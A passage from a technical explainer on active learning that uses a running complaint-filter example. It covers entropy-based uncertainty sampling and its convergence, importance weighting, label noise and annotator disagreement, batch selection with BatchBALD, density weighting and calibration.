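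Mussmann and Liang therefore warn against the common practice of starting with one label per class. A larger random starting sample requires more labels but is less likely to miss a cluster. Their theory also suggests a second explanation for why training on Lewis and Gale's chosen headlines often worked better than training on the full set. The chosen headlines may have moved the classifier towards fewer errors, and the full set towards a lower average loss.

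### Query rules with convergence guarantees

Entropy falls very quickly as the score s moves away from zero. At a score of 10 or −10, the chance of a query is 0.07% under the entropy rule and 9% under 1/(1 + |s|). Rules like the second still lead to queries on some confident predictions, and researchers have proved more about them.

Raj and Bach (2021), in *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, analyse the query probability 1/(1 + μ|s|) with the squared hinge loss. Setting μ = 1/b gives the rule that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used for the Perceptron. Raj and Bach assume that all points come from one distribution, which the Perceptron bound did not require, and they bound the chance of misclassifying a new point. If some linear classifier gets every point right by a clear margin, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n counts all points seen, labelled or not.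 If a share η of the points violates that margin, the bound can include an extra term proportional to η that more data doesn't remove.

Because the data are perfectly separable, the guarantee holds for any positive μ, including values above 1, where the equivalent loss is no longer convex. The bound loosens roughly in proportion to μ². In a test on artificial data with 200 features and μ = 4, the learner received 200,000 points and queried labels for 40,000 of them. It did better than a learner trained in the ordinary way on the first 40,000 points. With larger values of μ, the learner used fewer labels and reached almost the same accuracy, so the bound was too pessimistic to help in choosing μ.

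Another possible remedy for confident mistakes is to query points where the actual loss is high. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Loss and Uncertainty-based Active Learning Algorithms*, show that if the query probability rises with a point's expected loss, the equivalent loss is convex whenever the original loss is. Entropy equals the expected log loss only if the model's probabilities are right. For the complaint at 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits but the actual loss is 6.6 bits.

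The learner can't know a point's loss before it has the label, so it has to predict the loss. Haimovich and colleagues used a random forest trained on the points labelled so far. Their method, Adaptive-Weight Sampling, also divides the size of each step by the query probability, so a point that the learner rarely queries moves the model further when its label arrives. The average step is then the same as if the learner had queried every point.

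In single passes through six data sets, this method converged faster in most cases than querying by loss with a constant step. Predicted losses worked about as well as true ones. However, the random forest that predicted them was also trained on selectively chosen labels. If the learner has never requested a label for a message from a missed cluster, the forest has no high-loss examples from that cluster to learn from.

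### When features outnumber labels

Uncertainty sampling can also do worse than random sampling when every label is correct and the learner has missed no clusters. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, make the usual argument for uncertainty sampling, that random sampling wastes labels on points that an already accurate model is confident about. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, prove that this argument can fail if the points have many more features than the learner has labels.

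Suppose each message has 1,000 features and the employee has labelled 100 messages. The sign of one feature determines the class, and the other 999 features are random noise. With far fewer labels than features, logistic regression separates the labelled messages perfectly, and its weights are close to the sum of their feature vectors, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1.

If the labelled messages are on average 1 unit from the true boundary, the useful feature gets a weight of about 100. The noise doesn't cancel completely, and its combined weight is about √(100 × 999), or 316. The filter then misclassifies a new message 1 unit from the boundary about 38% of the time. If the learner instead picks messages only 0.1 units from the boundary, the useful weight falls to about 10 and the noise weight stays at 316. The filter then misclassifies the same new message 49% of the time, because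 labels near the boundary give very little information about which feature matters.

The theorem holds even if the learner selects points by their distance from the *true* boundary, so a poor first model does not explain the failure. The theorem requires many features, few labels, enough points near the boundary, and a budget in which random labels make up only a small part. Țifrea and colleagues note that entropy fails in the same way because it picks the same points in this setting.

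One study compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling on 15 real data sets, each with more than 100 features. To make conditions favourable, the researchers balanced the classes and removed the points that a linear classifier misclassified. Each run started with six random labels and continued until the number of labels reached a quarter of the number of features, or 3,000 on one very wide data set. On most data sets, random sampling beat uncertainty sampling more than half the time over a broad range of label budgets. On nine of the 15, the largest gains from uncertainty sampling were typically smaller than its largest losses. Choosing points by their distance from the boundary of a classifier trained on all the data was consistently worse than using the learner's own boundary.

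With larger budgets, uncertainty sampling overtook random sampling in nearly all cases. Starting with a larger random sample also helped, because it left fewer labels for points near the decision boundary. Removing the quarter or half of the points nearest the fully trained classifier's boundary helped as well, but that boundary isn't available during real training. Avoiding points near the learner's own estimated boundary didn't help, and even with some random queries mixed in, the learner did worse than purely random sampling at many budgets. Because the classes were balanced, the experiments don't show what happens with rare classes, where random sampling has its own difficulties.

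### Correcting the sample with weights

If a learner knows the probability U with which it queried a point, it can divide that point's loss by U. This cancels the effect of the query probability, so the average step is the ordinary gradient again. The technique is called importance weighting, and Adaptive-Weight Sampling uses the same division. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, developed a method of this kind because many earlier methods might never reach the best classifier, even with unlimited labels, if no available classifier separated the classes perfectly.

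*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that the weights remove the bias but add variance. The complaint that the model gives a probability of 0.01 should push the score by 0.99. With a weight of 1/0.08, it pushes the score by about 12 on the 8% of occasions when the learner queries it, and by nothing otherwise. The average is right, but individual steps vary widely. At a probability of 0.001, the weight is 88. Beygelzimer and colleagues had to control this variance to prove limits on the number of labels their method needs.

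A common remedy is to cap the weights. A point with a 1% chance of being queried should have a weight of 100, so a cap of 10 gives it a tenth of its proper influence, and some of the bias returns. *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data* (2019) notes that it is unclear how to set a cap that preserves theoretical guarantees, and derives a cap from a penalty on the squared weighted losses.

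Weighting the queried points cannot correct for points that the learner had no chance of querying. A full correction is therefore impossible if the learner always queries the highest-entropy points, or queries only those above a threshold. Farquhar and colleagues suggest drawing points at random, favoring those with higher scores, or sometimes picking uniformly at random.

Weights are also easier to derive for streams than for pools, as *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) explains, because each point in a stream is a fresh draw. In a pool, every pick changes what is left. For a pool of N points and M labels, Farquhar and colleagues give the m-th pick the weight

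$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,\pi_m}-1\right)$$

where π_m is the probability with which the learner made that pick. If the company draws 20 of 2,000 messages and all are equally likely, every weight is 1. If the first pick was ten times as likely as under random choice, its weight is 0.11, and if it was ten times less likely, its weight is 9.9. For a fixed model, the weighted average loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on all messages. It is most precise when the probability of a pick is proportional to its actual loss, which makes confident mistakes the most troublesome points once more.

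Farquhar and colleagues expected the weights to improve training, and in linear regression they did. A straight line fitted to curved data depends heavily on which points are used, and with the weights, a few labels gave nearly the best possible line. In neural networks that classified handwritten digits, the weights slightly reduced accuracy, although they removed the bias and did not increase the variance. In further tests with clothing images, balanced classes and another kind of network, training with the weights gave results similar to or slightly worse than training without them.

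Their explanation is that two biases offset each other. A flexible network fits its training points too closely, so its training loss is lower than its loss on new points. Choosing hard points raises the training loss. In the digit experiments the two effects were about the same size, and removing one left the other in place. The learner chose points by a randomised form of BALD, so the balance could differ for entropy. But entropy also favours points with a high expected loss.

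Farquhar and colleagues recommend weights for simple models that are unlikely to overfit, and for data with very unequal classes. They also recommend the weights for measuring a finished model's performance, since the model no longer changes in response to the labels. With these weights, the company could estimate its filter's error rate from messages chosen partly for their entropy, as long as every message had some chance of being selected.

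## Ambiguous and mislabelled points

Weights can correct for how a learner picks messages, but not for problems with the employee's labels. The best-known objection to choosing by entropy is that some messages have no right answer, or have one that people often get wrong, and a learner that always queries the message with the highest entropy may use many of its queries on them.

The problem can grow as the model improves. Suppose the company gets 30 thank-you notes a day in addition to its usual 2,000 messages, careful readers split evenly on how to label the notes, and the model always gives them a probability of 0.5. When the model's error rate on the usual messages is 15.9%, 373 of those messages have an entropy above 0.9 bits, so the notes make up 7% of all messages above that threshold. Their share rises to 42% at an error rate of 2.3% and to 73% at 0.6%. With random sampling, the notes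 would make up 1.5% of the labelled messages at every error rate.

### Variable labels, hard cases and slips

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes plausible differences of opinion from annotation errors. Earlier work often lumps the two together as label noise. For a learner that uses entropy, it also matters whether the errors depend on the message.

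A variable label has no single right answer, as with the thank-you note that may be sarcastic. It is a source of aleatoric uncertainty.

A hard case, such as a long order with a complaint in its last line, has a right answer that annotators often miss. Suppose the model gives such a message a probability of 0.5 and the employee mislabels 30% of messages like it. Her answer then provides 0.12 bits of information about the true label, instead of 1 bit. If the model gives another message a probability of 0.9 and she is sure to label it correctly, her answer provides 0.47 bits, about four times as much, but that message ranks lower by entropy. The two labels would be equally informative if her error rate on the hard message were 12%.

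A slip, such as a click on the wrong button, is equally likely on any message. Entropy can't predict it, because the learner computes entropy before the label exists. If the employee slips on 5% of messages, about one of her 20 daily labels is wrong whether the learner chooses by entropy or at random. But choosing by entropy makes slips harder to notice. If the model gives "complaint" a probability of 0.99 and the employee records "other", her label carries 6.6 bits of surprise and is worth checking. At a probability of 0.5, the right and wrong labels each carry 1 bit, so surprise doesn't help to identify the slip.

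### Do people and models find the same points hard?

Gruber and colleagues conclude that ordinary entropy sampling is unsuitable where people legitimately disagree, because high entropy may then be part of the task. How much this matters depends on how often the model is uncertain about the points people disagree about. *Interactive Learning from Multiple Noisy Labels* (2016) called it an open question whether real annotators disagree more about points near the decision boundary.

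*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compares eight image classifiers with the votes of human annotators. One test set had 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the other had 3,572 faces labelled by emotion. The rank correlation between a single model's entropy and the entropy of the human votes was 0.24–0.35 for the photographs and 0.42–0.55 for the faces. On 50.4% of the photographs, all eight models predicted the same class while the annotators disagreed.

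That last figure exaggerates the mismatch. Each photograph had about 50 votes, and a single dissenting vote counted as disagreement. The average vote entropy was only 7.5% of its maximum. For active learning, it is more useful to know how often people disagree where the models do. By Singh and Pakrashi's counts, people disagreed on 85% of the photographs that divided the models, compared with 64% of all photographs. For the faces, the figures were 88% and 72%. So people disagreed only somewhat more often on the points that divided the models than on the full set.

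These classifiers had also trained on thousands of labelled images. A learner with a few dozen labels is uncertain about many points because it has seen nothing like them, so its entropy probably follows human disagreement even less closely. This weakens the objection, since a smaller share of the labels goes to disputed points. But it also makes high entropy a poor way to find the points that need a second opinion.

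### Questions the model could not learn to answer

Much of the objection's reputation in recent work comes from *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021). The paper tested eight active-learning methods, including entropy and BALD, on visual question answering, in which a program answers a written question about a picture. The tests used five models and four data sets, the largest with a pool of 900,000 questions. The methods rarely beat random selection and sometimes did worse.

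To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and tracked the probability it gave to each correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the questions, this probability stayed low throughout. Labelling errors were too rare to explain so many failures. The researchers examined random samples of these questions and found that every one belonged to a recognisable group. Some required reading words in the picture, and others required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a car. Some required several steps of reasoning, and others were underspecified, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

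Only the underspecified questions have variable labels. Any annotator can read a word painted on a wall, but the models that Karamcheti and colleagues tested could not. Entropy can therefore stay high because of a limit in the model, even when every label is correct. Many current models can read text in pictures, so the same question could be an ordinary training example for them.

The active methods picked a large share of the unlearnable questions early on, and turned to easier ones only when the unlearnable ones began to run out. Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the hardest-to-learn half of the pool and reran the methods, which now used labels two to three times as efficiently as random selection. Removing a quarter of the pool helped less, and removing a tenth helped even less.

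This experiment helps identify the problem but doesn't provide a practical fix, because finding the questions to remove required labels for the entire pool. It also removed half the pool, which is more than the 25% to 30% that the model couldn't learn, so part of the gain may come from removing other questions.

Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, looked for the same effect in text. The task was to decide whether one passage implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their pool mixed 60,000 examples from three sources, and each learner started with 500 labels and went up to 4,000. Selection by entropy did not reliably beat random selection. On two of the three sources it finished at 84.3% and 66.3%, against 85.3% and 67.2% for random selection.

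After the researchers removed the hard-to-learn examples, entropy matched random selection on one of those sources and came within 0.3 points of it on the other. On a fourth source, which they used only for testing, entropy's lead over random selection grew from 1.2 to 3.6 points. Scores varied by up to about two points between runs, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Entropy did recover, but much less than it did on picture questions.

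In this experiment, the entropy learner began with easy examples and moved on to harder ones as its labels accumulated. This order fits the arithmetic of the thank-you notes, but Karamcheti and colleagues saw the opposite. The starting points may explain the difference, since the largest runs on picture questions began with at least 40,000 labels. Snijders and colleagues also found that the hardest examples in two sources often had wrong labels or no clear answer. In the third source, such faults were less common, and the difficulty seemed to come from long passages and reasoning about dates and numbers.

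BALD, the usual correction for variable labels, does not reliably solve the problem. It also picked the unlearnable picture questions. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) found that BALD's performance collapsed on emotion labels, where people often disagree, while entropy and random selection remained stable.

### Errors on hard cases compared with random errors

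If annotators make more mistakes on hard cases, a learner that selects them will collect more wrong labels. Those wrong labels might also do more harm than the same number of errors scattered at random. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) set out to separate the two effects.

Uy used three public data sets with two classes each: 569 breast tumours, 1,372 banknotes and 19,020 telescope events from MAGIC, which the classifier must sort into gamma rays and background. Uy ran the experiment on each data set with 100 random seeds, each of which split the data differently into a pool and a test set. Every run started with 20 correct labels and added five at a time until it had 120. The classifier was logistic regression, and the uncertainty-sampling learner queried the points with the smallest |2p − 1|, the margin between the two classes. With only two classes, this rule ranks points exactly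 as entropy does.

Uy then corrupted the labels in two ways, at average rates from 2.5% to 30%. Random noise flipped every label with the same probability. Hard-case noise kept the same average rate but made a flip more likely the closer a point lay to the boundary of a separate random forest classifier. For example, if the average difficulty in the pool is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the average error rate is 10%, the easiest points have a 2% chance of a flip and the hardest about 41%.

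The main measure was balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes), averaged over the run from 20 to 120 labels. With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling on all three data sets, by 1.77 percentage points on the tumours, 1.45 on the banknotes and 1.09 on MAGIC.

On the tumours, hard-case noise cut this advantage by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than random noise did at the six error rates from 2.5% to 20%. Uy found no statistically reliable difference at the two higher rates, or at any rate on the banknotes and MAGIC. The average advantage over the run never fell below zero for any data set, kind of noise or error rate. Uncertainty sampling came closest to failing on the tumours with 30% hard-case noise, where it ended 0.24 points behind after the last label, a gap well within the margin of error.

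To test whether errors on hard cases do extra harm, Uy reran uncertainty sampling with random noise, raising the error rate until the learner had about the same share of wrong labels as under hard-case noise. The learner did not do reliably worse under hard-case noise on any data set, though it should have if errors near the boundary were worse in themselves. On MAGIC it did better under hard-case noise, by 1.38 points at an average error rate of 10% and by 1.89 points at 15%.

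For the tumours, this makes the number of wrong labels a more likely explanation than their location. But the control matched the share of wrong labels only on average and only at the end of the run, so Uy doesn't rule out an effect of location. The right remedy depends on which explanation holds, because more reliable labels can reduce the number of errors, but extra harm from errors near the boundary would be a fault in the selection rule.

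The noise was artificial, and real annotators may not make most of their mistakes near a random forest's boundary. The 20 starting labels were always correct, so a random-sampling run at the 30% noise rate ended with about 25% wrong labels. A company that starts with unreliable labels could do worse, because the first model trained on them would guide the later queries.

### A higher score on one measure and a lower one on others

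On MAGIC with clean labels, uncertainty sampling finished 1.12 points ahead of random sampling in balanced accuracy but 2.21 points behind in average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks gamma rays above background. Its gamma-ray detection rate was also lower when the false-positive rate was capped, by 3.20 points at a cap of 1%, 5.19 at 2%, 8.31 at 5% and 9.23 at 10%. These are the caps that matter to users of this data set, because mistaking background for a gamma ray is the worse error.

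Uy doesn't identify the cause. One plausible explanation is that the learner requests most of its labels near a probability of 0.5, which improves the boundary there. A strict limit on false positives puts the cut-off at a higher probability, where the learner has requested few labels. Label noise can't be the cause, because the labels in this comparison were clean. The company would face the same risk if it used its filter to send only near-certain complaints straight to a manager.

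### Asking more than one person

The simplest remedy for wrong labels is to ask several people and take the majority answer. If each person is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three is wrong 10% of the time. If each is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is still wrong 35% of the time, even though it takes three times as many labels. If readers split evenly on a note, the majority answer is as random as a single reader's.

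Relabelling only the points where a second answer is likely to help takes fewer labels than relabelling every point. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) scores labelled and unlabelled points on the same scale and requests the next label for the point with the lowest score. The score is a weighted average of the probabilities that the model, the previous annotators and a uniform distribution assign to the point's most likely label.

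Suppose there are two classes, all weights are equal and annotators are right 90% of the time. If the model gives a new message's most likely class a probability of 0.6, the message scores (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55. Another message already has the label "complaint", but a model that wasn't trained on it gives "other" a probability of 0.95. Its most likely label is therefore "other", with a score of (0.95 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.52. This score is lower, so the method selects that message for checking before it selects the new one for labelling. If the model had given "complaint" a probability of 0.95 instead, the score would have been 0.78 and the new message would have come first.

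Goh and Mueller, who work at the data-quality company Cleanlab, report that their method trains more accurate classifiers with far fewer labels than many other methods need. They also intend the score to give low priority to points that many people have already labelled without agreeing. With two classes, the formula doesn't always do this. If ten annotators split evenly and the model is also undecided, the score is 0.5, the lowest possible, so the method selects the message for an eleventh label. A limit on the number of labels per message would prevent this.

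Where people legitimately disagree, Gruber and colleagues argue that the model should learn to predict the spread of answers instead of a single label. They describe a method by Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé that first trains a separate model to predict how much annotators will disagree. The learner queries points where this predicted disagreement differs most from the classifier's entropy. For the thank-you note, both are 1 bit, so the difference is zero. For the Portuguese complaint, the classifier's entropy is 1 bit but the predicted disagreement is near zero, so the learner queries it. A drawback is that several people must label the same messages before anyone can train the disagreement model.

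### Sending hard messages to better annotators

A company with several annotators can instead choose who labels what. It can sort the chosen points by entropy and the annotators by accuracy, then give the most uncertain points to the most accurate annotator until that person has no time left, and continue down both lists. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) proves that this minimises the largest chance of error on any one label, provided that errors become more likely as entropy rises and less likely as the annotator's accuracy rises.

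For example, suppose the chance of mislabelling a message is its entropy times the annotator's error rate. Two messages have entropies of 1 and 0.4, and two annotators have error rates of 5% and 30%. If the better annotator labels the first message and the other labels the second, the chances of error are 5% and 12%. If they swap messages, the chances are 30% and 2%.

Ahadi and colleagues combine this rule with a limit that skips any point too likely to get a wrong label. In simulations, their full method usually scored highest, by margins that ranged from very small to very large. On a heart-disease data set it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.778, compared with 0.358 for choosing by entropy with the same rule for assigning annotators. But the simulation made a label wrong whenever its estimated noise was 0.2 or more, and the method accepted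 only points with estimated noise of at most 0.2, so it was bound to avoid almost every wrong label, as Ahadi and colleagues partly acknowledge. Under the simpler of the two noise formulas they simulated, with annotators assigned at random, random selection beat entropy on four of the five data sets.

A test with music clips is more informative. In the original collection, 44 paid workers had sorted 700 clips into ten genres, with an average accuracy of 73%. Each worker had heard only some of the clips, so Ahadi and colleagues simulated the missing answers from the workers' estimated error rates. The F1 scores after ten rounds were:

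| Choice of clips | Random annotator | Assignment by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.650 | 0.677 |
| Highest entropy | 0.671 | 0.690 |

Entropy beat random selection even when annotators were assigned at random, which counts against the objection. Assigning annotators better helped about as much as selecting clips better. The full method, which also limits noise, reached 0.682, slightly less than entropy selection with better assignment alone. Majority voting came last with 0.577. It uses several labels per clip, so the same budget covers far fewer clips.

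Assignment has its own drawbacks. The company must know how accurate each annotator is, which requires messages with trusted labels. The music test used 140 of its 700 clips for this. With one label per message, nobody catches the best annotator's mistakes. Ahadi and colleagues also warn of unfairness, since an annotator with a poor early score may never get the hard cases that would show improvement.

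### Discarding doubtful labels and allowing "cannot tell"

The company in the running example has only one employee to ask, and she may repeat a mistake if she sees the same message again. The company could instead ask her about a similar message, as *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) proposes. One of the paper's filters trains several simple models on different parts of the labelled data and flags a label if fewer than half of them predict it. The learner then treats the area around the flagged point as unlabelled and picks another point there.

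Shafir and colleagues built this for methods that spread a small number of labels across the whole pool, not for entropy. It clearly improved those methods when the label errors were artificial, but the gain was small on an image collection in which 40.2% of the human labels were wrong. Human errors tend to cluster, so a replacement from the same area may be just as hard to label. For this case, the researchers added a version that gives less priority to areas with many suspect labels, and it generally did slightly better.

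An entropy learner would need a similar safeguard. When the learner discards a label, the model becomes uncertain about that area again and the learner returns to it. This is useful if the label was a mistake, but wasteful if the area is full of ambiguous messages. The safeguard can also discard correct labels on hard cases, because simple models are often wrong about the points that entropy selects.

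Another option is to let the employee answer "cannot tell". The query still takes her time, but the learner avoids training on a guess. It can also learn which messages get this answer and query fewer of them. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a second classifier separates learnable examples from unlearnable ones and is updated between rounds. However, a tired employee may answer "cannot tell" for every difficult message, including those with a right answer that the model needs.

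### When the objection should change the choice of method

Uy's results and the music test both suggest that moderate labelling errors alone do not justify giving up entropy. The case against entropy is much stronger when a large part of the pool is ambiguous or too hard for the model, as with the picture questions, and when the model has already learned most of the rest.

The company can check for ambiguity by having two people independently label the same 50 high-entropy messages. If each is wrong 12% of the time, the break-even rate in the earlier example, they will disagree on about 21% of the messages. If they disagree much more often than that, the employee's time is probably better spent on messages the model is somewhat more confident about.

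If the two people agree but the model stays uncertain about similar messages after dozens of labels, the labels are probably not the problem. The company needs a model that can use more of the information in each message.

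## Near-duplicates, outliers and overconfident models

Suppose a fault in one customer's mail program sends the company 20 copies of the same message in a day. The model gives "complaint" a probability of 0.5, so each copy has an entropy of 1 bit, the highest possible. A learner that queries the 20 messages with the highest entropy may have the employee read the same message 20 times. All her answers are correct, so the remedies for bad labels don't help. The waste comes from scoring each message as if it were the only one the learner would query.

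A program can delete exact copies before scoring, but it is harder to catch near-copies, such as hundreds of complaints about one late delivery that differ only in the order number. To check for them, the company can label one example from the batch, retrain the model with it and score the rest again. If the other entropies fall sharply, most of the batch was redundant.

### Why two copies are worth less than twice one copy

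Take two copies of point B, the Portuguese complaint. Half of the plausible models give B a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so each copy's label on its own provides 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. Adding the two scores gives 1.06 bits for the pair.

The true figure is lower. Averaged over the two halves, the labels are "complaint" twice with probability 0.41, "other" twice with probability 0.41, and one of each with probability 0.09 for each order. The entropy of the pair is 1.68 bits. If the learner knew which half was right, 0.94 bits would remain, so the two labels together provide 0.74 bits of information about which half is right. The second copy adds only 0.21 of those bits. Twenty copies can't provide more than 1 bit, because the uncertainty about which half is right is only 1 bit, but their scores add up to 10.6 bits.

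Even 0.21 bits is an overestimate, because the calculation treats the second label as an independent judgment of the message, and the employee will probably give identical messages the same label.

The entropy of a single model's predictions can't measure the overlap between near-duplicate messages. Under one fixed model, the labels of different messages are independent, so two messages with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint entropy of 2 bits whether they are copies or have nothing in common. Measuring the overlap requires a committee or a posterior over models, because then the first label changes the prediction for the second message.

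Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, extend BALD, the information-gain score for single points, to a whole batch of b points:

$$I(\theta; y_1,\dots,y_b) = H(y_1,\dots,y_b) - \sum_{i=1}^{b} H(y_i \mid \theta)$$

The first term is the entropy over every possible combination of labels. Ten points with ten classes have 10 billion combinations, so BatchBALD computes this term exactly for only about the first four points, then estimates it from 10,000 sampled combinations.

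Comparing all possible batches would also take too long, so the method starts with the point that has the highest individual gain, then repeatedly adds the point that raises the joint gain most until the batch is full. A point never adds more gain to a batch than it would to a subset of that batch, so this procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. Kirsch and Gal point out that EPIG, which measures information about predictions, usually lacks this property, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

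Kirsch and colleagues tested the method on a set of handwritten digits containing three slightly different versions of every image, requesting labels ten at a time. Choosing the ten images with the highest BALD scores did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still worked well. On the original digits, BatchBALD reached 95% accuracy after a median of 200 labels, against 250 for BALD, so ordinary data can contain enough similar images to make BALD less efficient. On a harder set with 47 classes of letters and digits, BALD did no better than random selection, even with batches of five. BatchBALD did better than random, and the images it selected covered the classes more evenly.

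### Drawing at random in proportion to the score

BatchBALD's disadvantage is that it takes a lot of computation. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) reports timings on a pool of 10,000 points. BatchBALD took more than nine minutes to choose 10 points, an hour and a half to choose 100, and over eight hours to choose 500. Picking the points with the highest individual scores took 0.2 seconds for each batch size. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) presents an approximation to BatchBALD that saves the most time on large batches.

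A much simpler repair is to draw the batch at random and favour high scores. In the version that suits entropy best, the chance of drawing point i is

$$P(i) \propto s_i^{\beta}$$

where s_i is the point's score and β sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. At β = 0 the choice is purely random, and as β grows it approaches taking the top scores. With β = 1 it resembles the stream rule that queries in proportion to entropy.

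Suppose the 20 copies have an entropy of 1 bit each and the company's other 1,980 messages have 0.2 bits each. A batch of 20 then contains about one copy with β = 1, about four with β = 2, and nearly all copies with β = 8. Because the method doesn't check for duplicates, it keeps them from filling the batch only when they make up a small share of the total score.

Kirsch and colleagues justify the random draw by arguing that scores go out of date as soon as the model learns something. They trained a digit classifier on 20 labels and then added points one at a time by BALD score. After about 50 additions, the images that had originally scored in the top 1% tended to rank near the bottom, because the learner already had labels for similar images. They also froze the scores and kept labelling images from the old list. From a start of 20 labels, the frozen list worked as well as fresh scores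 for about 20 more labels and then fell behind. From a start of 120 labels, it worked for another 50. The company could therefore begin with small batches and enlarge them later.

On digits with four copies of each image, drawing points at random in proportion to their BALD scores clearly beat taking the top scores and came close to BatchBALD. With β tuned to 8, it beat BatchBALD, though in practice there are seldom spare labels for tuning β. The random draw also helped plain entropy on a set of partly hidden characters, where taking the highest entropies had selected characters that nobody could identify.

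### Entropy multiplied by distance

A learner can also avoid overlap by measuring how far each candidate is from the points it already has. Chilamkur and Hochbaum (2026), in *Diversity-Based Active Learning*, choose the point with the highest value of

$$H(x)\cdot \min_{l \in L} d(x, l)$$

where L is the set of points already labelled or chosen and d is a distance. Once the learner has picked one of the 20 copies, the rest are at distance zero and score zero.

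They measure distance between the model's predictions instead of between the inputs. For the company's two-class filter, suppose the labelled messages all have predictions near 0 or 1. The first pick has a prediction of 0.5, and the next about 0.25 or 0.75. This spreads the batch over different levels of confidence, but it would treat the Portuguese complaint and the sarcastic thank-you note as duplicates if both had a prediction of 0.5.

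Chilamkur and Hochbaum tested the rule on 20 data sets with random forests, starting from 100 random labels and adding 25 at a time. After 400 labels, it was more accurate than random selection on 19 of the data sets, and its average lead across all 20 was 2.4 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the distance, since leaving out the entropy factor lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on average. The comparison didn't include entropy alone, so it doesn't show how much adding the distance improves on ordinary uncertainty sampling.

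Choosing points by the distances between inputs worked less well. On one artificial data set, always choosing the point farthest from the labelled ones gave 73.5% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for random selection. On a set of spam emails, it also did slightly worse than random selection, which Chilamkur and Hochbaum attribute to outliers and to features that don't help predict the class.

### Strange inputs that hardly matter

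An outlier is a point unlike almost everything else in the pool, such as a message that a faulty program has turned into random symbols. If the model has never seen such symbols, it may give the message a probability of 0.5, which has the maximum entropy. Even if the employee can recover the text and label it correctly, the label does little to improve the model, because the company may never receive another message like it. Queries with no close neighbours in the pool are a sign of this problem.

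Density weighting multiplies the entropy by how typical the point is:

$$H(x)\cdot\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{sim}(x, x_j)\right)^{\beta}$$

Here sim is a measure of similarity, N is the size of the pool, and β sets the influence of density. Settles and Craven used a score of this kind, information density, for tagging text. With β = 1, the garbled message scores 0.02 if it has an entropy of 1 bit and an average similarity of 0.02, while an ordinary message with 0.8 bits and a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.24.

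The same weighting can cause the learner to overlook a small group that matters. If Portuguese messages are 1% of the pool, they have few neighbours and score low, even though the company wants them classified correctly. EPIG handles this case better if the sample of target inputs represents those messages fairly.

Density weighting also makes the duplicate problem worse, because 20 copies of a message raise one another's average similarity. Distance weighting, by contrast, favours outliers. The mixed method that Frey tested, which picks varied points from the more uncertain half of the pool, avoids some of the overlap but doesn't protect against outliers. Grouping the uncertain messages by similarity and querying a central message from each large group guards against both duplicates and outliers, but misses small groups.

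BALD is prone to choosing outliers too, because a label reveals more about a model's parameters where data are scarce. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues, 2021) added images of white noise to a set of handwritten digits, so that noise made up 20% of the data. BALD picked the noise images more often than the paper's own method did, which favours examples that should improve predictions on a separate validation set.

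That result is weaker evidence against BALD than it first appears. After a warm-up period, noise made up about 20% of BALD's choices, the same as under random selection, so BALD neither avoided noise nor favored it. The other method could also use every candidate's label before choosing, which a learner that has to buy labels can't do.

### Confident predictions about unfamiliar inputs

A model may also give an outlier almost no entropy, so the learner never queries it. The exclamation-mark filter from the discussion of selective training is an example. Its training messages had either one or three exclamation marks, and ordinary training set its weight to 1.02. For a message with ten, it computes log-odds of 10.2 and a complaint probability of 0.99996. The entropy is below 0.001 bits, though the filter has never seen a message with that many. *JUCAL* notes that neural networks often behave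 the same way far from their training data.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the messages to which it gives a complaint probability of 0.8 should be complaints. To check this, the company needs labels for randomly chosen messages, since it can learn little about confident predictions from messages chosen for high entropy. Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error. To compute it, the company groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If one group has an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, its gap is 0.15.

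Temperature scaling is the standard repair. It divides all the model's raw outputs by one number T, the temperature. In terms of the original probabilities, the result is

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 makes predictions less confident, and a T below 1 makes them more confident. T is chosen to minimise the log loss on labelled points that the model didn't train on.

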